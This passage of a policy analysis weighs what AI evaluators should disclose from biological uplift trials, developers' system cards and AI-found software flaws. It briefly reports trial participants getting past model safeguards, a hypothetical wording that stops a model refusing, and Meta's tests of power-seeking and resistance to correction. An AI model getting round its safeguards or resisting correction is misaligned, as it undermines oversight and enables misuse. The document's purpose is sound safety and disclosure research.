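| Scoring | Published the pass marks, the analysis plan and the code | Explained the scoring in general terms and withheld the private answers |
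| Participants' work | Published the number who completed each step; the list of public files does not include the AI chats | Published overall scores and summaries of behaviour |
| Reason given | An advisory board weighed the risks and authorised publication | Leaving out operational detail would prevent misuse |

Hong and colleagues could publish their tasks because they had chosen harmless ones. The cells, bacterium, virus and genetic material had no connection with one another, so someone who completed every task would not have made anything dangerous. The board that authorised publication included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, but the paper doesn't record what they discussed. Two of the board's ten members represented funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum. Some people in the industry think the methods of uplift trials should be shared only within trusted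 networks, yet the Forum helped pay for a trial with an unusually full public description.

The most sensitive part of that description is probably the count of people who failed at each step. It shows which steps are hard but not how to get past them. The chats would show much more, including which questions produced useful answers. Hong and colleagues don't explain why they left the chats out, but omitting them was sensible for privacy as well as security.

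Zhang and colleagues also had a practical reason for secrecy. Two of their benchmarks were public, and a few participants found the questions online. The team stopped collecting data on one of the two benchmarks early.

### Would hiding the finding have been worse?

Zhang and colleagues call their result a "barrier-lowering" attention hazard, because people without training can learn from it that AI can replace some of the expertise they lack. They published it anyway, arguing that concealment would make a fast-changing risk harder to see and govern. They say they left out anything instructional and reported only aggregate results.

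In Bostrom's terms, the result is closer to an idea hazard, because experts had already been warning about AI and biological weapons for years. Leaving out instructions does little to reduce that kind of hazard. The finding that would most encourage a misuser is probably that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure counts people who didn't mention a problem, so it is weaker evidence than a direct test of the safeguards.

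Publishing the new trial added little hazard because a similar result was already public. Two months earlier, the AI Security Institute had reported a large gain for non-experts who used AI to write laboratory protocols. That earlier report also reduced the benefit of publishing, since governments had already been warned. But the new trial used different tasks and several models, and compared novices with experts, so officials who doubted the earlier finding had more reason to take it seriously.

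The weakest part of the team's argument for publishing is that they treat concealment as the only alternative. They could have told AI companies and governments first, then published after a fixed delay, but they don't discuss this option in their statement on the ethics of publication. Delaying the general finding would have achieved little, because no quick fix stops a model from being good at biology, but it might have given companies time to strengthen their safeguards. Publishing the overall result still seems right, because governments and companies could act on it and it gave misusers little they could apply.

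### What RAND and OpenAI withheld in 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024), compared 12 three-person teams, each of which planned an imaginary biological attack. Eight teams had an AI model and the internet, and four had only the internet. Experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The AI teams' plans averaged 0.22 points lower, a difference that could easily have been chance, and no team's plan was good enough to carry out.

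RAND withheld the names of the two models to avoid misconceptions about any one model, not to prevent misuse. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that readers needed the names to compare results across models. The models date from summer 2023, so RAND could now name them with almost no added hazard. RAND also rewrote the prompts it printed so that they would not reveal how the teams had got past the safeguards, but it printed extracts from the models' answers on the grounds that similar information was already online.

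OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biology experts and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, AI raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Neither difference was significant after the company corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI withheld the task list and scoring rubrics as information hazards but published one sample task and some example criteria.

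OpenAI also treated the participants as a possible source of leaks. They passed background checks and signed non-disclosure agreements, and each task concerned a different biological agent so that nobody would learn the whole process of making a weapon. The company limited the trial to 100 people partly to reduce the number exposed to dangerous information. This made the safety finding less reliable, because a trial of that size could detect only very large effects.

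Withholding the rubrics is easy to defend, but the case for withholding every description of the tasks is weaker. Walsh criticised the trial for using a single threat scenario, while OpenAI had written that the five tasks involved different agents and processes. A list of the tasks, even with the agents' names removed, would have helped readers judge how broad the trial was.

### Is a null result safer to publish?

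The hazard of publishing a trial's tasks and answers doesn't depend on whether AI helped. A null result is less encouraging to a misuser than a positive one, but an answer key for a dangerous task is just as useful to them either way. Hong and colleagues' tasks were safe to print because the team had chosen harmless ones before the trial began, and they would have been equally safe if AI had made a large difference.

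A misuser can also learn from a null result where else to look. RAND's highest-scoring team was an extra one, added because the other teams were struggling to get help from the models. Mouton and colleagues attributed its score to careful reading of published research rather than to AI, and suggested that the literature might be the more worrying resource. Null results also become outdated as models improve. If a report lists the steps at which mid-2025 models failed to help novices, a misuser could retry those steps with a better model.

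If evaluators describe null results in full and positive ones only vaguely, readers will get a distorted picture. Suppose AI doubles the odds of success, and researchers run 100 trials, each with a 36% chance of detecting the effect. About 64 would find nothing significant, and readers would get full details of only those trials. A team that usually publishes its methods would also reveal a positive result by withholding them. It would be better for evaluators to decide what to publish before seeing the results, as careful researchers already do with their statistical analysis.

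Readers also have more need to see the tasks when a trial finds no difference between the groups. If people with AI do much better than people without it, the AI helped with those tasks, whatever they were. Equal results could mean that the AI was useless, or that the tasks were so hard that almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues published enough for readers to see that the second explanation is a serious possibility. They also reported a change that a short summary might have left out. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, but before anyone analysing the results knew who had used AI.

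Readers of the trial by Zhang and colleagues can more easily trust that AI helped than judge what it helped with. The AI group also did better on the two public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can inspect. But readers can't tell whether the private questions measure skills that matter for a weapon. Full disclosure wouldn't entirely solve this. People who had run such trials told McCaslin and colleagues that it is hard both to design a task that represents a dangerous skill well and to know how well it does so.

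Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to report the scores of people alone, AI alone and the two together, with the uncertainty in each. These scores are useful and safe to publish whatever the result, because they don't reveal any questions or answers.

### Testing a document instead of a model

All four trials varied people's access to AI. Researchers could use the same design to vary access to a document and measure the rise in success probability that reviewers usually have to guess. Everyone would get the internet and a current AI model. One group would also get the full method description, another would get a redacted version, and a third would get neither. Suppose 20% of people succeed without the document, 21% with the redacted version and 40% with the full one. The redacted passages would then account for 19 of the 20 extra percentage points, which would be a strong reason to publish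 only the redacted version.

One task in Zhang and colleagues' trial hints at what such a test might find. They gave every participant the main published paper on the problem, and AI then made no significant difference to scores, which averaged 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. They suspect that the paper had already supplied much of the information that several leading models would have provided.

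The evidence is weak, because only about 15 people did the task and the instructions were accidentally missing a section. Since everybody had the paper, the trial also can't show how much the paper helped. Measuring that would take four groups: people with neither resource, with the paper, with AI, and with both. When Zhang and colleagues tested AI models on their own, without the paper, the models found suitable literature. A document that is already public may therefore add little for someone with a good model.

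### The ethics of a disclosure trial

A trial that gives a dangerous document to a hundred strangers publishes it on a small scale. Researchers could vet participants and require them to keep the document secret, as OpenAI did, but the people who pass such checks may differ from the people who would misuse it. Researchers would also have to tell volunteers enough about the material for them to give informed consent. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends formal ethical review of studies with human participants even when the law doesn't require it, and the case for review is stronger when a study deliberately hands out sensitive information.

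Researchers could avoid most of this by writing a matching document about a safe microbe, with the same kinds of instructions and troubleshooting notes, and testing that instead. They would learn how much such details help people in general, but not whether a particular dangerous document contains the detail somebody needs.

The result could be hazardous too. If a trial reported that one page doubles a novice's chance of success, misusers would learn which page to look for. The researchers should therefore agree in advance who will see the detailed results.

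### How many people would it take?

Trials must be very large to detect small effects reliably. The table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success without the document | Success with it | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |

Detecting the rise from 2% to 3% in the last row would take about 7,600 people, roughly fifty times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, but a rise that small could still matter a great deal if the harm were a pandemic. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by counting the steps people complete, not only final successes. They could also give each person several tasks, some with a relevant document and some without. The documents would have to be different, because people would remember what they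 had already read.

Reviewers should not treat a statistically insignificant result as evidence of safety. OpenAI points out that standard methods mainly guard against false alarms, whereas missing a real danger may be much worse. Reviewers would do better to ask how large an effect the trial failed to rule out. If a document could plausibly have tripled the chance of success, a reviewer shouldn't approve it just because it might also have had no effect.

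Novices might gain nothing from a document that would help a trained biologist, so a trial of novices alone could miss the people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". In OpenAI's trial, the experts gained more than the students, but their expertise may not have been the reason, because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

Even a very large trial couldn't measure attention hazards, because the researchers tell participants what to attempt. It also wouldn't measure how much defenders gain from reading the same document.

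A disclosure trial would usually be too expensive and too slow for deciding whether to publish one paper. It makes more sense for material that evaluators produce repeatedly, such as answer keys or notes on where novices got stuck. One trial with harmless versions of that material could inform dozens of decisions, though someone would have to repeat it as AI models improved.

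## AI developers' reporting rules

A company can't run a disclosure trial before every model release, so it needs standing rules about which parts of an evaluation to publish. The Frontier Model Forum published one set, its reporting tiers, on 18 March 2025, mainly to keep hazardous details from the public. McCaslin and colleagues, whose main concern was that the public gets too little information, followed in August with a checklist called STREAM.

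### Who sees what under the tiers

The Frontier Model Forum based its tiers on discussions among its member companies and outside experts. Its starting principle is that information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create an information or attention hazard.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, scientific field, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, example tasks\*, analysis method\*, main findings\*, limitations, and full methods and results for public benchmarks |
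| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results\*, elicitation techniques\* |
| 3. Private | The developer and others who must act on the risk, sometimes including government | Specific weaknesses in a model\*, training data, private datasets |

Eight of the 18 items have an asterisk, which means that their tier can change with the result. Footnotes let developers withhold two more, the exact subfield and the participants' backgrounds, if the results are worrying.

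The Forum's advice on naming models is inconsistent. It favours naming a model that is already public, because outside security experts can then help fix the problem, but it also says not to publish which model was tested if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase the risk. Both pieces of advice apply to a public model with a serious weakness. A developer's own system card already identifies the model, so the developer can only withhold the weakness.

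### Elicitation and claims of inability

The experts the Forum consulted disagreed about elicitation, so the Forum put the details in the second tier. Developers can still publish a measure of their effort and general principles, such as letting the model use tools.

The brief also reports that "some experts" argue developers should be more open about everything when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They reason that there should be less to misuse because evaluators have already checked that the ability is absent, and that outsiders need the details to check a claim that a safety decision depends on. If a model crosses a danger threshold, the developer might publish little more than an overall risk level.

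The need for outside checking is the better reason for disclosing test methods. A company that wrongly reports that its model lacks a dangerous capability may release it without needed safeguards, whereas a false alarm leads to unnecessary ones. A finding that a model lacks a capability also depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to elicit it. This argument supports putting elicitation details in the public tier, at least for models that a company declares harmless.

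The claim that there is less to misuse is true of the model's own answers but not of the answer key. Someone could also try the published elicitation techniques on a better model a year later.

### When a weakness can come out

A specific way to exploit a specific model belongs in the third tier, shared only with the developer, the evaluator and any security agency that needs to act. The Forum would allow wider sharing after the developer fixes the weakness or after a set period (it suggests 12 months). Before then, evaluators can tell trusted networks that some model is exploitable, as long as they don't reveal which model or how to exploit it.

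The two conditions suit different models. A company that hosts its own model may fix a weakness within a week and then has no need to wait a year. No fix can reach every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so only the time limit can end the secrecy. Waiting a year reduces the risk, because better open models will probably have replaced the weak one by then. But the same technique may still work on its successors, so evaluators should try it on current models before publishing, even after the year has passed.

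### STREAM and third-party attestation

Each of the 28 items in STREAM has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a whole point for meeting the fuller requirement. For each benchmark, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to report the usual details of the method, from the threat model to the results. They also ask which scores would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, whether the sample question is typical, and who built and graded the test.

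The developer should also state, once for the whole report, what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. All of this has to be in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for details that a reader must look up in the original benchmark paper.

The first version covers only benchmarks, so it doesn't settle how to report uplift trials. It also grades only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a poor test.

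Few of these items are hazardous, and McCaslin and colleagues mark the ones that might be. Developers can black out major parts of a sample question, omit methods for getting past safeguards, and leave out sensitive details of elicitation or of staff disagreements. McCaslin and colleagues' examples of information hazards include detailed guidance on acquiring a weapon or completing a critical part of an attack, and little-known details about particular pathogens. Developers can also withhold other details if they reasonably believe publishing them would be against the public interest.

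A developer that withholds details must publish a third-party attestation, a statement from an independent body that has seen them. The developer then loses no points for the omission.

Readers learn almost nothing from an outside body's statement that it received the prompts, but if it says that it read them, spent two weeks trying to improve on them and could not raise the score, readers learn most of what they would have learned from the prompts. Under STREAM, the outside body should vouch for the rigour of the work when elicitation details are sensitive, but a footnote on methods for bypassing safeguards mentions only sharing them with at least one third party. The stricter rule would be better for both.

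### One biology test under both sets of rules

Suppose a company writes 60 private questions about faults in virology experiments. Its new model gets 35% right with ordinary prompting, and 55% when it can search the internet and the testers take the best of five answers. Virologists average 40%. The testers also find a wording that stops the model from refusing.

| Part of the evaluation | Frontier Model Forum | STREAM |
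|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Full version for trusted networks | Attacker, kind of weapon and ability made public |
| Sample question | Public, with hazardous details blacked out | The same, plus a sample answer and a note on whether it is typical |
| The other 59 questions | Private | Not required |
| The three scores | Public, unless the result is too sensitive | Public, with error margins |
| Search and best of five | Principles public, details for trusted networks | Public in detail, with attestation for anything sensitive |
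| What 55% means for the risk | Risk level public, detailed interpretation for trusted networks | Thresholds, reasoning and disagreements public |
| Wording that stops refusals | Private until a fix or a set period | Withheld if a third party sees it, but the effort made public |

STREAM and the tiers conflict most over interpretation. Suppose the company decides that the model is safe to release because real laboratory work is much harder than answering questions. Under STREAM, the company would publish that argument and the score that would have changed its mind. Under the tiers, it would share most of the argument only with trusted networks. STREAM's rule is better here because the argument contains no instructions, and readers badly need it when a score of 55% for the model against 40% for virologists looks alarming.

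The company could satisfy both McCaslin and colleagues and the Forum on elicitation by describing its techniques as general principles, since internet search and taking the best of several answers are already familiar. The two would conflict if the testers had also trained the model on specialist data, because McCaslin and colleagues want a description of that data for full marks, whereas the Forum would keep specifics private. Attestation would suit this case, since a government institute could examine the data and state whether the training was a serious attempt to bring out the model's ability.

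Disclosing the threat model need not be hazardous either. A description as short as "novices trying to make a known virus" would meet much of STREAM's minimum without being a full threat model. The sample text by McCaslin and colleagues adds a budget of about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree, but these details wouldn't help a misuser, who already knows their own budget and education.

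Both sets of rules send sensitive details to much the same people, but the Forum does not ask those people to tell the public anything. The company could follow the Forum's tiers and still meet much of STREAM if one of its trusted readers wrote a paragraph for the system card.

Governments have begun to give their own advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols transparently. This advice is closer to STREAM, although a company can document a dataset without publishing it.

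### Review inside the company

Before a company publishes information about its evaluations, someone there has to decide what to cut. Companies have described what they intend to publish more clearly than how they will make that decision. McCaslin and colleagues quote Anthropic's promise to release key information about its evaluations, "not including sensitive details", and OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for deciding to release a model. In these quotations, neither company explains who decides what is sensitive.

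Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, is a shortened version of an internal document. The company says it removed three kinds of material: proprietary information, information that could help threat actors, and preliminary analyses that it was still refining. Only the second is an information hazard. The other two may be good reasons for a company to keep something private, but they have nothing to do with public safety. Readers can't tell which reason applies to each gap unless it is labeled.

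Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, which covers all its models, with a table of contents entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]" and omits the appendix's title. Removing the title might be justified, because a title can reveal an idea, but a reader can't judge whether it was.

METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, did see more of that report when it reviewed the section on whether Anthropic's models could automate research. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) lists what METR had: a version with five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It also tries to mark each conclusion that relies on private evidence. This is a good example of attestation and much better than a note confirming receipt, but the review did not cover biology.

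The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude, Anthropic's own model, read and assessed an incident redacted from the public version of the company's August 2026 risk report. This may be a useful extra check, but it is not an independent review because Claude is Anthropic's product. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but had not done so when the article appeared.

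Time also affects the quality of internal review. McCaslin and colleagues cite past releases in which staff had only hours or days to interpret the results. They want companies to publish how much time staff had, because it indicates how carefully the company judged the model's risk. It would also be a fair guide to how carefully the company judged the risk of publishing the report, since with two days left it is easier to delete a whole section than to consider each sentence in it.

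### What Anthropic and Meta left out in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 has strict safeguards and is for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and is for vetted users. The card reports its scoring in detail, including the scales that biology and chemistry experts used to rate the model's help, each expert's rating, and the company's thresholds for concern. On two long virology tasks, for instance, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the threshold of 0.80.

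The card includes no sample questions from those tasks, and it refers readers to earlier cards for detailed descriptions of the tests. Anthropic doesn't cite an information hazard as the reason for this, and that reason would be hard to believe for descriptions it has already published. Convenience is a more likely reason. Readers can still find the descriptions, but the card would get no credit for them under STREAM.

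More surprisingly, Anthropic describes how the model goes wrong. Expert testers found errors of scale and guesses presented as confident figures. This might lead a misuser to distrust the model's numbers, but it wouldn't supply the right ones, and according to the card, the people who caught such errors had expertise. For other readers, the passage is some of the best evidence about why the company thinks the model falls short of its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon.

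*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees that the model probably falls short of that threshold. The reviewers complain that the judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. They also found no sign that an outside organisation had checked the biological and chemical claims, although Anthropic had let outsiders test the model for other risks. At a minimum, they want an assessor to see all the private data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion, and they cite a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's risk reports as an example.

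The reviewers could make their most specific criticism only because Anthropic had published the limits it placed on the model during elicitation. In a test of designing RNA sequences, people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The reviewers estimated that the people had received two to ten times more resources, and suspected that a larger allowance would raise the model's score. They quote prices of $300 to $750 for a scientist's time and $50 for the tokens, which would put the ratio nearer 6 to 15 if the tokens were the model's only cost. Either way, publishing the limits let outsiders raise a serious objection while giving misusers almost no help, since anyone who wants more from a model will think of letting it run for longer.

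Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a fairly small open-weight model for writing software. Meta published its prompts and settings, the kind of elicitation detail that the Forum would usually reserve for trusted networks. Publishing them posed little hazard because the model did no better in biology than other open models that anyone could already download. Meta disclosed less about its own biology tests. One has 400 questions based on 60 laboratory protocols for 15 low-risk organisms that stand in for dangerous ones, but the description doesn't name the organisms or include a sample question.

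Meta tested whether the model sought power or resisted correction and found nothing concerning, but it left out the results, saying the research was "too nascent for meaningful interpretation". That reason concerns the quality of the results, not the risk of misuse, so Meta could have published them with that warning instead of asking readers to trust a reassuring summary. Meta also did not test what would happen if someone retrained the model for harm, which is an important gap because anyone can modify the model. The report states this, so readers can take it into account.

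### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* is the available comparison of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's reports. It covers three reports from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so it may not describe the companies' 2026 system cards. None of the three, including Anthropic's, included a sample question or full elicitation details. Those omissions might have had something to do with hazard, though other omissions in the reports plainly did not.

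Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three tests and roughly level on the other three. Knowing how experts score doesn't help anyone make a weapon, but it changes how worrying Gemini's results look.

OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, using an easier answer format. SecureBio, which helped create the test, later used a harder format and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1, showing a real improvement that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended format, which SecureBio published only after OpenAI's report, but a sentence about the easier format's limits would have helped.

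Outside evaluators can also publish their own findings. SecureBio has assessed OpenAI models before release and independently published a report on GPT-5.5. In another assessment of pre-release models, it gave the number of benchmarks, the question formats and its overall conclusion about how much the models might help experts. Independent publication has an advantage over attestation in a system card because the developer doesn't write the report. But SecureBio earns money from licensing its tests to AI companies, so it isn't wholly disinterested.

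### Do the tiers follow from the four criteria?

The Forum's tiers only partly reflect the factors that determine marginal hazard. Counterfactual availability explains why the Forum wants full reporting for public benchmarks, and actionability explains why a general threat model can be public when a full one can't. But the tiers hardly distinguish between kinds of misuser. A detail that only a trained virologist could use gets the same treatment as a prompt that anyone could paste. The tiers account for hazard decay only in the case of specific weaknesses. Threat models, elicitation techniques and private datasets have no date or condition for release, although a technique that is new this year may be common knowledge among developers by next year. STREAM has the same gap, since a developer that obtains an attestation never has to revisit the withheld details.

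The asterisks make the tiers more flexible, but they depend on how alarming the result is rather than on how much a document would help someone cause harm. An alarming score may justify withholding the name of an unprotected model, but it doesn't make a sample question more useful to someone planning misuse.

The tiers also mix hazard with commercial interest. The Forum gives both misuse and "proprietary concerns" as reasons for keeping training data private, and it groups proprietary benchmarks with hazardous ones. Its members are competitors who own most of this material. They may be right to protect it, but a company shouldn't be able to describe a trade secret as a biosecurity precaution.

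The advantage of sorting by category is speed. A developer can assign an item to a tier in a minute, whereas RAND's review form takes a team more than an hour to complete and can still produce a misleading score. The tiers therefore make sense as a first sort. The four criteria are most useful for items in the second and third tiers, where a category often contains both harmless and hazardous material. In the 60-question example, the company might find that 45 questions deal with routine laboratory faults that any good chatbot can diagnose. It could still keep those questions private to stop future models from training on them, but it should give that as the reason.

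## Evaluations of AI hacking ability and deadlines for disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum would allow a weakness in an AI model to be disclosed after it is fixed or after a set period. Software security has used these two conditions for decades, and it has better evidence than biology on how quickly a disclosure stops being dangerous. AI evaluators also need software security's disclosure rules for their own work, because a model that is good at hacking can find real flaws in other people's software during a test, which the evaluators then have to report in addition to describing the test.

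### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a flaw in private, then publishing after a fix or a deadline. The Paraphrase Project copied the practice for DNA screening. In software it usually goes like this:

1. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and works out who maintains the software.
2. The finder sends the maintainer a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem, which starts the clock.
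3. The maintainer checks the report, judges how serious the flaw is and writes a fix.
4. The maintainer releases the fix, often with a short public notice and a number in CVE, the standard catalogue of known flaws.
5. Users install the fix.
6. The finder publishes the technical details, either after users have had time to update or when the deadline passes.

Disclosure deadlines exist because a company without one can keep putting off an expensive repair while its customers don't know they are at risk and a criminal may find the same flaw. Ninety days is a common limit, largely because Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, adopted it in 2014. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally allows 45 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero allows only seven days, since secrecy then mostly keeps the victims uninformed.

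A fix also reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one and see what changed. In open-source software, the change is in a public repository. The danger can therefore rise when the fix comes out, because attackers now know where to look and most users haven't updated, and then fall as they do. For this reason, Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix before it publishes the details, if the maintainer met the deadline.

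### How long flaws used to stay secret

Before AI models could find flaws in bulk, many stayed hidden for years. In RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 flaws for which a private group had built working attacks. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a stock of such flaws in a year.

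If that figure were typical, a finder could keep a flaw secret for 90 days with little risk of a criminal finding it in that time. Herr, Schneier and Morris reported a much higher figure in *Taking Stock* (2017), where 15% to 20% of flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The samples probably explain much of the difference. RAND's group held flaws that were usable in attacks, while the other data came from flaws people had reported to software makers, which may be easier to find twice. Neither team could count criminals who found a flaw and told nobody, so both figures are probably too low.

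### What AI changed in 2026

Both estimates are now out of date. By mid-November 2026, the number of software flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but with 100,000 flaws that share amounts to about 1,400, roughly twice as many as the year before.

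Anthropic has the best public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw. It uses its Claude models to search open-source software, and by 2 November it had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects to their maintainers (Anthropic, 2026). It knew of fixes for 629 of them, or 12%. Anthropic calls a flaw it has reported "disclosed", which, as Openwall (2026) points out, means that it has told the maintainer, not the public.

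VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the part of the site that lists each flaw, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The total of 5,083 is almost the same as Anthropic's, so the disagreement is about which flaws count as fixed. Anthropic may not mark a flaw as fixed until it is ready to reveal it. About two months earlier, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity had found a similar gap, with 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard, and suspected instead that nobody was reviewing the ledger closely enough (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

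Garrity's most striking figure, that maintainers had fixed 0.8% of Anthropic's findings, is unfair because most of those findings were candidates that Anthropic had not yet reported. But there is a backlog even if only reported flaws are counted. On 22 May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, which left 1,499. By November, 4,458 had no known fix. Some of those reports were only days old, and some may be mistaken, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check.

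Most of the delay comes from manual work. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and check whether a fix already exists, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Large companies have more staff for this, and Anthropic reported that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many fixes as usual. But companies' security response teams have told VulnCheck that they are overwhelmed too.

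Smaller batches of bug reports seem to lead to fixes more often. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, describes a Microsoft team that used AI to find flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. The team sent 59 reports, and 38 of them (64%) led to fixes that are now in the official code. Linux also has far more developers than most open-source projects, so batch size can't fully explain the high fix rate.

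### Should deadlines get shorter or longer?

AI has strengthened the case for shorter deadlines. If one company's model can find a flaw, another model can probably find it soon afterwards, so a flaw kept secret is likely to be rediscovered sooner than RAND's figures suggest. Garrity found 18 revealed flaws in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic told them. Some of those fixes may have been accidental, and the revealed flaws are not a representative sample, so this doesn't give a new rediscovery rate. But it is consistent with several people now searching the same code with similar tools.

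How far other tools lag behind the best closed model matters a good deal. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. In about half a year, anyone with an open-weight model may therefore be able to find a flaw that only the best closed model can find today.

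The backlog is a reason for longer deadlines. By 2 November, maintainers had fixed only 629 of all the flaws Anthropic had ever reported, so at least several hundred of those reported by 22 May, 164 days earlier, must still have been unfixed. A strict 90-day rule would have required Anthropic to publish the details of all of these unfixed flaws. A deadline works by putting pressure on maintainers who could fix a flaw but would rather not, so it is much less effective with a volunteer who has 40 reports to handle and a day job.

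The finder of a flaw can save maintainers time by including a tested fix in the report. If a company's model found the flaw, the company can presumably use the model to draft the fix. The finder can also report the worst flaws first, although Claude's severity ratings are a poor guide to which those are. By Garrity's count, among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%.

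### A public record of secret findings

Anthropic's ledger also shows how to be open about withheld material. Before telling the maintainer about a flaw, Anthropic publishes only a date and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the full write-up. After sending the report, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery. It names the project and the type of flaw only when the time allowed for a fix has run out, and it usually publishes the write-up later. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check the write-up against the hash, which would no longer match if Anthropic had changed a word.

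Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, so the early entries carry almost no hazard. Project Zero reveals more at that stage. In a trial that began in July 2025, it names the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw. This warns companies that build on the product, but it also creates an attention hazard, which is larger now that an attacker can have an AI model search the named product for flaws.

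Safety evaluators could use hashes for answer keys, prompts and scoring rules. A company that withheld its 60 virology questions could publish a hash of them before the test, and an outside reviewer could later confirm that the company had not swapped hard questions for easy ones. But the withheld text must be hard to guess. A list of ten answers from A to D has only 4¹⁰ (about a million) possibilities, and a laptop could try them all in seconds. Adding a long random string to the file before calculating the hash solves this.

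### Remaining hazard at 30, 90 and 180 days

Suppose a maintainer releases a fix, and the finder has to choose when to publish the full details. Under fast patching, such as automatic updates, half of the remaining unpatched machines update every 15 days. Under slow patching it takes 120 days. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that attackers have worked out the flaw from the fix by day 30, an 80% chance by day 90 and a 95% chance by day 180. All of these numbers are invented. The hazard that publishing adds is then roughly:

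added exposure = share of machines unpatched × chance that attackers don't yet know

| Days after the fix | Unpatched, fast | Unpatched, slow | Attackers don't yet know | Added exposure, fast | Added exposure, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 84% | 50% | 12.5% | 42% |
| 90 | 1.6% | 59% | 20% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 180 | 0.02% | 35% | 5% | 0.001% | 1.8% |

When machines are patched quickly, publishing at 90 days adds little exposure, but it adds about 40 times as much when patching is slow. By day 180, more than a third of the slowly patched machines are still open to attack, but publication adds less than two percentage points to exposure because attackers almost certainly know about the flaw already. Publishing the details may do more good than harm by then, since they help defenders recognise an attack and give slow organisations a reason to update.

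AI models probably help attackers reverse-engineer a fix sooner. If the chance that attackers know the flaw by day 30 rises from 50% to 90%, the exposure that publication adds under slow patching falls from 42% to about 8%, while the expected share of machines at risk without publication rises from 42% to 76%. The marginal hazard of disclosure falls because more machines are at risk even without it, so a low marginal hazard is not necessarily good news.

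The days in the table start from the release of the fix, not from the private report. If the fix arrives on day 80 of a 90-day deadline, users have only ten days to install it before publication, and 63% of fast machines and 94% of slow ones are still unpatched. Project Zero's extra 30 days reduces this problem for the fast group, since only 25% of those machines are still unpatched if publication waits until day 110. If there is no fix, every machine is exposed and attackers have had no fix to study, so publication adds nearly the whole hazard at once. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger have no fix.

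### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

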